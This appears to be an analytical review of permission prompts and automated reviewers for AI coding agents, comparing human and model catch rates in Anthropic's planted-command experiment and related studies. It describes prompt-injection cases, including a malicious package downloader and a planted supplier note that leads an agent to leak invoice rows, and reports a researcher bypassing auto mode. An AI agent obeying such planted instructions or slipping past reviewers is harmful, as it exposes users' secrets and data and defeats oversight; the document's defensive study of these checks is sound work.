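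Outsiders have trouble testing auto mode's reviewer in isolation because Anthropic hasn't released its source code. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, had to test it inside Claude Code and could score only the actions that the agent proposed. The study put the instruction to take each action in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. When it put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared auto mode with other approval systems but ran the reviewer on GPT-5.6 Luna, so its results may not apply to the Claude model that Anthropic uses by default.

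The *Ajar* result fits a design that treats the user's words as authorization. This design helps when a user really wants something unusual, but it offers little protection to someone who has pasted in a stranger's instructions, like the Anthropic employee in the internal exercise. Anthropic has since added rules that the user's approval can't override, which by default cover sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

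When auto mode launched, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argued that protection based on AI can't be dependable because the same input may not always produce the same decision. He wanted a sandbox by default instead. He also pointed out that auto mode let agents install a project's listed packages, so it wouldn't stop an attack hidden in one of them. In August he agreed that a reviewer was better than constant prompts, but noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers. He asked for more independent evidence on prompt injection.

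Although people are inconsistent too, as supporters can reply, a shared reviewer fails differently from a crowd of users because an attacker can rehearse against the same product that the victims use. A method that works once may then work on many of them. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger, a security researcher, got past auto mode in 60–80% of a small number of runs in August 2026. It recommends isolation by the operating system and control over outgoing network traffic. Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks, which can't show how auto mode performs against someone who keeps adjusting them.

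Users can combine an automated reviewer with a sandbox. If a sandboxed command in auto mode needs the network, the agent lists the hosts, and the reviewer judges them along with the command. If the reviewer approves, those hosts open for that command only. In Manual mode, a user who clicks "Yes" opens a host for the rest of the session. The automated reviewer grants less access here than a person would because it can easily decide again each time.

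### Can users see and contest the rules?

Michael and Roesner complained about opaque reviewers and also observed that, in much research, developers set one policy for everybody. The coding tools, by contrast, let users read and change the rules. Claude Code users can add to or replace four lists, written in ordinary language, of what the reviewer should trust, allow, refuse unless the user clearly asks, and always refuse. When the reviewer blocks an action, the user can look up the command and the name of the rule, then let the agent try again. Codex users can also edit the policy, and they can approve a refused action for one retry, although the reviewer may refuse it again.

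This control has limits. In most Claude Code sessions, the user gets only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and no explanation of why it applied. Users can also accidentally discard the rules against force pushes and production deployments if they write a new list of refusals without the marker that keeps the built-in ones.

A user can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer should enforce it until the user lifts it. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the boundary can disappear with the message that contained it. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces.

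Users can contest an automated reviewer's refusals more easily than its approvals, because a refusal leaves time to object. If the reviewer wrongly approves a deletion, the user may not find out until the data is gone, and correcting the rules then helps only with later deletions.

### Predicting what the user would choose

Another approach is to learn each user's preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant decided whether to share personal data in 20 situations, such as booking travel or managing money. They could answer yes or no, either for that occasion or permanently. In five of the situations, the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

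The researchers then built a model to predict these answers from a person's earlier decisions and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on its highest-confidence predictions. With no history for a person, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it noticeably. People often made consistent choices within one area of life, but they were much more willing to share data permanently for entertainment than for finance.

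The study was about personal data, not terminal commands, and the participants were answering hypothetical questions. A more basic problem is that a model can accurately predict a user's choice when that choice is a poor one. No participant gave appropriate permission for every item. Participants who wrongly believed that the assistant needed some data shared it about 78% of the time, so a model trained on their answers would learn to overshare.

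In an AI editor, a model that predicts the user's choice would learn from people who approve almost everything. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right about their choice 97% of the time and never stop a harmful action. Prediction is better suited to preferences, such as whether a developer likes the agent to commit its own work, because the user's usual answer is by definition the right one.

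## Do users notice the one dangerous request?

The approval rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, 93% and then 97%, don't measure how many dangerous requests users stop, because both figures mix dangerous requests with harmless ones, which are far more common.

### Why an approval rate isn't enough

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 5 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and approves the other 99.95%. A reviewer who refuses 300 requests at random, without reading any, approves 97%. The second reviewer has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of approving all 5 dangerous requests, but looks more careful than the first if we judge by approval rate alone.

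Two other measures distinguish them. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the 5 dangerous requests | 99.95% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 300 at random | 97% | 3% on average | 3% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
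| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The catch rate and the false-refusal rate are only informative together, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous request, and one who approves everything never refuses a harmless one. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer isn't distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work. A developer who answers fifty prompts a day would see one of these dangerous requests about every 40 working days, and might never learn that it was dangerous. Researchers therefore plant dangerous requests.

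### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

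The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval: about 12% to 16%). Claude Code's automated reviewer refused 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless requests, so we can't tell how well they separated dangerous requests from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, roughly the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse the planted command. In that case, some of them must have been reading the prompts. By the same comparison, the 5% refusal rate late in a session is little better than refusing at random. But the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

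The announcement also gives no false-refusal rate for the reviewer in this experiment, and a reviewer could catch 89% of dangerous commands by refusing nearly everything. Anthropic's earlier false-refusal rate of 0.4%, which Ji and colleagues cite in their independent evaluation, makes that unlikely, but that rate comes from other actions and an earlier version of the reviewer.

### What a person adds to the reviewer

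Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The reviewer refused 937 commands in total, so both refused 137. Both allowed the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer refused | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

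Requiring both the tester and the reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands in total, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gain would have been larger if the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Testers refused 13.6% of all the planted commands. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the reviewer allowed. They caught only 6, which would rarely happen by chance, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the protection a second check provides. Perhaps the danger in those commands was less obvious to everyone.

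A careful owner of the code might add more. If *h* is the share of the reviewer's misses that the person catches, the combined catch rate is

0.89 + 0.11 × *h*

For the testers, *h* was about 5%. An owner who caught half of the reviewer's misses would bring the combined rate to 94.5%. An owner might catch that many because the reviewer's mistakes in Anthropic's March tests were mostly about what the user had agreed to, which the owner would know. The testers knew little about the project that the reviewer didn't. They had no customer database to recognise and couldn't remember which branches a colleague still needed.

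However, to catch the dangerous requests that the reviewer misses, the owner has to check the ones it approved, which are nearly all of them. In the example with 10,000 requests, a reviewer that caught 89% of the dangerous ones and refused 0.4% of the harmless ones would leave the owner about 9,956 to check. On average, about one in 18,000 of those would be dangerous, compared with one in 2,000 before the review.

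People may also check less carefully when they know a machine has already looked. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's experiment, cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without one missed 3%. An owner's check is therefore more promising for a short list of risky actions, such as changes to production, than for everything the reviewer passes.

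Users who worry about the consequences may still be careless. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved some actions without close review, even though 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets and 62% about unsafe commands.

Users can also miss problems when they make an effort to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an agent's work. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was much the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They were checking work rather than answering permission prompts, but the study suggests that a user's confidence in a command is a poor guide to whether it is safe.

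### How far the result applies to real projects

The testers had little reason to be careful. They were in an environment built for the study, where a deletion would do them no harm and reading every prompt would slow them down. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the request anyway. Developers working on their own code have more to lose and would probably catch more dangerous requests.

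Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, partly supports that guess. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets more quickly and accurately. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Having something at stake should therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

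The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. We can't tell which influence was stronger, but a personal stake would have to make a very large difference to raise the figure from 13.6% to anywhere near 89%.

It's also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. They are "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison reproduced. If many of them rarely used a terminal, some of their misses came from not understanding the command.

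Anthropic chose the planted commands and used the results to justify a change to its own product. It didn't publish the commands or say how many different ones it used. If there were only a few, the reviewer may have been judging the same commands repeatedly, and the 1,053 decisions would be weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic says the testers didn't know what it was measuring. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* calls the study "double-blind", but Anthropic doesn't describe any blinding of the people running it.

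Clearly dangerous commands also suit a reviewer that works mainly from text. *Shall We Approve?* used a harder test, in which each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes this:

`make clean && make`

Whether a command is safe depends on the tools it runs in the project. Approval systems that judged only the text blocked both dangerous commands and closely matched safe ones. Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects, blocked only 1.0% of the safe commands. A person who reads only the prompt would have the same difficulty telling safe commands from dangerous ones.

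Willison gives an example in which an attacker exploits this. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests:

`uvx fetch-model-files .`

The downloader is itself malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. The command fits the developer's request to run the tests, so a user who compares it with the task would probably approve it too.

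### A browser game with warned players

No outside group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. The closest comparison is a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players are warned that some of an AI coding agent's commands are threats, then approve or deny them under time pressure. The game recorded 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, about ten per play. About 34% of the commands were threats.

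The average player caught 66.3% of the threats, and the type of threat made a large difference.

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /` | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the machine | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running hostile code | Contacting an unknown service with `curl` | 33.4% |
| Reading something outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

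Players stopped 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands. The reviewer caught almost the same share of Anthropic's planted commands, but those were different commands, so the similar rates don't show that players are as good as the reviewer. The players' results do show that many people can recognise a blatant threat when they are looking for one. Anthropic's testers may have missed so many planted commands more because they weren't looking for threats than because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

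The players' vigilance led them to block many safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears old build output, 45% of the time, and a command to use an internal package server 59% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Seven percent of players approved everything.

Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general kind. They may have judged the familiar command without reading the history.

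The game differs from Anthropic's experiment in several ways, including the warning, the clock and the number of threats, so we can't say how much of the gap between 66.3% and 13.6% comes from any one of them. People who choose to play a game about spotting threats may also be better at spotting them than most people.

An article on scalex.dev welcomed Anthropic's change of default but warned about the 11% that the reviewer missed. It recommended better sandboxing and narrower permissions for agents.

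### Did attention fall, or were the testers different?

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17% of the planted commands shown early and 5% of those shown late. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people.

Suppose there are two kinds of tester, readers who refuse 30% of dangerous commands and clickers who refuse 5%, and neither rate changes as they see more prompts. If the group that sees the planted command early is half readers and half clickers, it refuses 17.5% of the time. If only clickers get through the 50 prompts that precede the command in the late group, that group refuses 5% of the time. These rates nearly match Anthropic's, even though no tester has become less attentive.

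The groups could plausibly differ in this way because people who approve quickly get through more prompts in the same time. Long sessions may also involve different tasks and commands. Placing the planted command at random would help only if readers and clickers were equally likely to reach the later positions. Anthropic says the command appeared "partway through" each session but doesn't say how it chose the point. It also didn't report how many testers were in each group, so the 5% could be based on a small number of people.

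The browser game partly avoids this problem. scalex.dev grouped plays by the number of commands completed, then tracked each group's miss rate from start to finish. It left out players who blocked everything. In every group, the miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again near the end. A change in who was playing can't explain that rise, but players may have rushed as time ran out.

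Together with the five-day experiments on habituation, these results indicate that fading attention is probably part of the explanation. They don't show that an individual developer's catch rate falls by more than two thirds after 50 prompts. To measure that, researchers would have to show the same people dangerous commands both early and late, without the first one leading them to expect another.

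### Why people miss rare targets

Even someone who isn't tired tends to miss things that rarely appear. Radiologists and airport screeners have this problem, since most scans show no cancer and most bags contain no weapon. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in the laboratory. When they cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

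People could miss more rare targets because they become worse at recognising them or because they demand stronger evidence before they say "yes, that's one". Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. Let *H* be the catch rate and *F* the false-refusal rate, and let *z* convert each rate into a position on the bell curve. Then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

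threshold = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before refusing. A reviewer who catches 84% of dangerous requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a threshold of 0. If the threshold rises to 1.5, the reviewer catches only 31% of dangerous requests and refuses 0.6% of harmless ones, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

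Rarity mostly affects how much evidence people need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time with searches where they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by only 0.13, which could be chance. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in reluctance, so the true effect may be smaller than 1.80.

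Early research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an occasional signal, also found that the rarity of signals affected people's threshold but not their sensitivity. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948–1950, in which people's detection of rare signals fell steeply within the first 30 minutes. Unlike Mackworth's participants, developers don't watch prompts continuously, so their detection may decline differently.

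A higher threshold is partly reasonable. Suppose a command looks suspicious in a way that is 100 times as common among dangerous requests as among harmless ones. If only 5 in 10,000 requests are dangerous, there is still a 95% chance that this one is harmless, so a user who thinks "it's probably fine" is right. But the user should still check. When a day's work is at risk, a ten-second check saves time on average if the chance of danger is above one in 2,880, and here it is about 5%.

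People also stop searching sooner when what they are looking for is rare. According to a leading theory that Caruso and colleagues describe, people have a second threshold for how long they look before deciding there is nothing to find. In a permission prompt, a user who stops early might read `npm run` and skip the rest of the line.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks do the opposite and count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare. Developers get a kind of feedback after each approval, because they see the command run and can continue working. This result is just as reassuring when the command has secretly copied a password, so permission prompts probably encourage the higher threshold.

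Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

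Most of this research uses targets that are much more common than a dangerous command is likely to be. Most comparisons in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of searches, and few went below 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials to study rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see.

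A permission prompt usually shows one command, and the user can read all of it. A dangerous request should therefore be easier to detect than an object hidden in a picture, but only if the user reads the command. Testers who clicked "approve" without looking at the command had no evidence to which they could apply a high threshold. Rarity helps to explain why careful people miss a dangerous request, but habit or a wish to finish the task may explain more of the 86.4% that Anthropic's testers missed.

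### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used the flagged sessions from May and June 2026 to compare manual approval with auto mode. These sessions came only from account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. The grading model scored the severity of any harm from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

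Serious harm (severity 7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, which partly addresses the objection that the test environment was artificial. But the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the lower rate, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety system may flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions and serious harm occurs in 24 of them, all of which the system flags. If it flags 381 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 1,000 auto mode sessions, the share is 2.4%. The two modes are equally safe in this example, but auto mode looks much safer because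 the system flagged more of its harmless sessions. Finding the same gap at every severity level doesn't rule this out, because all the levels come from the same flagged sessions.

The users and their work may also have differed. Auto mode wasn't yet the general default, so many of its users had probably chosen it, and some people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Manual-approval sessions would then contain more opportunities for serious harm, however carefully people answered the prompts.

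Grading by a model adds another uncertainty. If the grading model overlooks the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer, it will undercount the harm the reviewer let through. The grading model also has to infer what the user wanted, which the reviewer had difficulty with in Anthropic's tests. The company didn't report how often people agreed with the grades or how many sessions it compared, so we can't calculate a margin of error.

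The 6.3% also doesn't show that a user approved each harmful action. Many Claude Code users have saved allow rules broad enough to let an agent run almost any program without asking, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. Anthropic didn't say how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions had triggered one.

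## Can a better prompt improve the decision?

Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands with an ordinary permission prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how many they would have caught with a better one. A designer can change the information a prompt shows, its wording, the effort it takes to approve, what the user approves (one call, a plan or a standing rule) and how often the prompt appears. The main experiments on these choices used mock dialogs or simulated agents, and none took place in an AI editor.

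### Making people look at the part that matters

A security dialog often contains one item that should decide the answer, such as the name of a program's publisher. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to draw attention to that item. Some designs only highlighted it. Others also disabled the risky button for a few seconds, or until the user dragged the mouse across the item or retyped it. The safe button always worked immediately.

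In one experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that asked them to install a Microsoft plug-in. Some saw the real publisher's name, while others saw "Miicr0s0ft". The researchers looked for designs that reduced installations of the fake plug-in more than the real one, since a design that merely made installing tedious would discourage both. Six designs that delayed access to the install button did better on this measure than the ordinary dialog, five of them by a statistically reliable margin.

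New wording helped less. The researchers tried shorter button labels and a note that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise, but dropped both from the next experiment because they did so poorly. Böhme and Köpsell found that wording can change how many people accept a consent dialog. But wording that makes everyone more reluctant doesn't help them tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

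Making users wait longer has the same weakness. The next experiment used a prompt that asked for access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer. Increasing the delay from five seconds to ten reduced approvals of the harmless cookie request as much as approvals of the dangerous file request.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a line in a familiar dialog changed to tell people to press "No". Only 14% noticed the change at once in the ordinary dialog, and bright highlighting raised that to just 15%. With the five designs that held back the button, between 44% and 74% noticed at once, and retyping did best.

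People with the ordinary dialog had seen it more often because they could dismiss it faster, but the gap remained in a group that saw it just 22 times, about as often as people saw the slower designs. Only 13% of that group noticed. However, nothing was at stake, and people who found the delays annoying had an extra reason to try "No" when it became available.

*Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, found that some of these designs also became less effective with more repetition, but the two that forced people to interact with the text did not. This is a stronger result than for warnings that change their appearance, which only slow habituation, but it also comes from an artificial task.

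An AI editor could make the user retype the most important part of a command, such as `D:\` before erasing a drive. These experiments give some support to Crane's proposal that a person should type a volume's name before deleting it. But retyping only ensures that the user reads the characters. Crane could have copied out `3d2c42fb` without learning that the volume held live data.

The designer also has to know which part of the prompt matters. An installation dialog names one publisher, but the dangerous part of a shell command can be anywhere in the line. The extra effort is also a problem, since people needed a median of 37 seconds to work out the mouse-dragging design the first time. Practice brought this below five seconds, but the design still added three or four seconds to each answer.

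### Showing what the action would lead to

Even a user who reads every word of a request can miss a danger that comes from earlier steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains invoice rows the user said not to send.

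*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different prompt helps people catch requests like this. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. Each person answered 12 requests about email, documents or purchasing, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

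The plain prompt gave a short description of the action, and another version added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A log version also quoted the user's original restriction and listed every earlier step in order. The summary version contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones in a statement above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

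| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing the exact arguments reduced harmful approvals from 55.0% to 43.3% and added only about seven seconds. AI editors usually show the full command already, so 43.3% is the better baseline for judging how much they could improve. The log reduced harmful approvals by another 10.8 points but took 15 seconds more. Participants rated the log and the summary as much more demanding than the plain prompt.

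The summary's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary also didn't help when the danger passed through several intermediate steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version.

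The summary group caught 76% of the harmful requests and the plain-prompt group caught 45%, partly because the summary group refused more requests of every kind. By the measures in the previous section, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to 1.8 with the summary, while the threshold for refusing fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. If the plain-prompt group had kept its sensitivity but refused harmless requests as often as the summary group, it would have caught about 57% of the harmful ones. More than half of the gain therefore seems to come from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

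The summaries in this experiment were always correct, but an editor would have to generate them itself. Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether software could do this. Their monitor tracked which files came from which and compared each action with the user's restriction. It detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent's harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100.

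When the record was incomplete, the monitor's detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. An AI editor's record would often be incomplete, because the editor may not see what `pytest` does after it starts. A confident summary that leaves something out could be worse than none if users stop checking for themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this by showing people summaries that are deliberately wrong.

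### Asking for a rule instead of an action

A user who sets a standing rule answers once for a whole class of actions. In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared standing rules with two other designs. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a personal assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

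One group approved every action by hand. Another answered only the requests that a model passed on to them. The last group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
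| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant do nearly all the required work.

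The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Private information is the clearest example. Choosing "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Another 23 chose "ask". When prompted, 15 of those 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. Some participants changed their minds after the task began. They saw 56 prompts for actions like those they had earlier said "never" to, and they approved 24 of them.

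Yan couldn't determine why people with standing rules approved more when asked. They saw only the prompts their own rules produced, so their 66.8% isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates. Someone inclined to refuse a request may already have blocked it with a "never" rule. But this can't explain the whole result, because the group still blocked less overreach even when automatic refusals are included. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

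People in the automated review group saw fewer prompts but refused overreach no more often than people asked to approve every action. They had more reason to be suspicious of each prompt, since seven of their ten were about overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the other group. Fewer prompts could still help over weeks, though. The simulated day took only two minutes to supervise, which is too short to test the effects of fatigue.

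Recruitment is a weakness of the study. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for standing rules because that group was small. The later recruits don't explain the finding, because among the 94 usable participants from before the change, the standing-rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything. But only 16 of those 94 had standing rules. If the assignment was meant to be even, chance would rarely produce such a small group, so some people may have dropped out when they had to write rules. That would make the groups less alike than random assignment suggests.

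Yan also counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if a participant might have welcomed it. In the group that approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the group's blocking rate would have been about 68%. The rules were also so broad that a single deletion rule had to cover both a duplicate itinerary and an old work timesheet, so "ask" was often a sensible choice.

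An allow rule in an AI editor can cover a single command, and developers usually save one after seeing the same prompt many times. By contrast, Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen any prompts, which may be why they so rarely chose "allow". Yan suggests that software could wait for a pattern and then propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient the user has repeatedly approved. Users would then have some experience of the requests a rule covers before accepting it.

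It is unclear whether approving a whole plan works better than either approach. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, but nobody planted harmful steps in those plans to see whether users would catch them.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

People caught far more bad requests in these studies than in Anthropic's experiment. The table counts Yan's overreach actions as bad requests and includes the browser game for comparison.

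| Group | Bad requests | What participants knew | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code testers | One per session | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues: plain prompt | Half | That they were reviewing an agent's requests | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: summary | Half | The same | 75.8% | 14.2% |
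| Yan: approve every action | 7 of 18 | That they were supervising a new assistant | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev: browser game | About 34% | That some commands were threats | 66.3% | No overall figure |

The prompts don't account for all of this difference. Even with the plain prompt, users in Hossain and colleagues' study had a catch rate more than three times that of the Claude Code testers. The study's users only had to judge requests, while the testers had coding work to finish. Bad requests were also common enough in the study for users to expect them, and people need less evidence to refuse a request when they expect bad ones.

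A rough calculation shows how much this readiness to refuse could matter. If Hossain and colleagues' participants had kept the same sensitivity but refused only 3% of harmless requests, about the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts, the plain-prompt group would have caught about 27% of harmful requests and the summary group about 46%. The gain from the better prompt would have shrunk from 31 percentage points to 19. Even 19 points may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that people keep reading prompts when almost every request is harmless.

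The requests also differed. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, while the overreach in Yan's study included $12 of travel insurance. If the results depended on how hard the bad requests were to spot, the Claude Code testers should have done best. They did worst, which suggests that many weren't really examining the prompts, and a clearer explanation wouldn't help people who don't read it.

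The comparison is good evidence that people can catch far more than 13.6% of bad requests under some conditions. But it can't show how much a new prompt would raise the catch rate in Claude Code, or whether Yan's prompt was better than Hossain and colleagues' plain one. To find out, researchers would have to give different prompts to people doing the same work, with harmful requests as rare as they are in practice.

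### What a good prompt should show

The experiments, together with the data losses described earlier, suggest that a prompt should show the user's own request or restriction, the exact action, its consequence and whether it can be undone. If a developer asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the prompt might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| You asked | "clean up old branches" |
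| Action | `git push origin --delete feature/login feature/search` |
| Effect | Deletes two branches from the shared server. `feature/search` contains work that is not in the main branch. |
| Undo | Only if someone still has a copy of the branches |

The user's own words make overreach easier to spot, because the developer can see that the request didn't mention the server. They also help software detect it. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitor from comparing actions with the user's restriction, it caught only 37.5% of the violations that built up over several steps, and its false alarms tripled. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools keep a user's boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. Repeating an instruction such as "don't push" in each relevant prompt would also remind a user who gave it hours earlier.

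A permission prompt should show the exact action as reported by the software that will run it, because an agent's paraphrase could leave out the dangerous part. Hossain and colleagues note that some tools have shown users a prompt that didn't match the action that ran.

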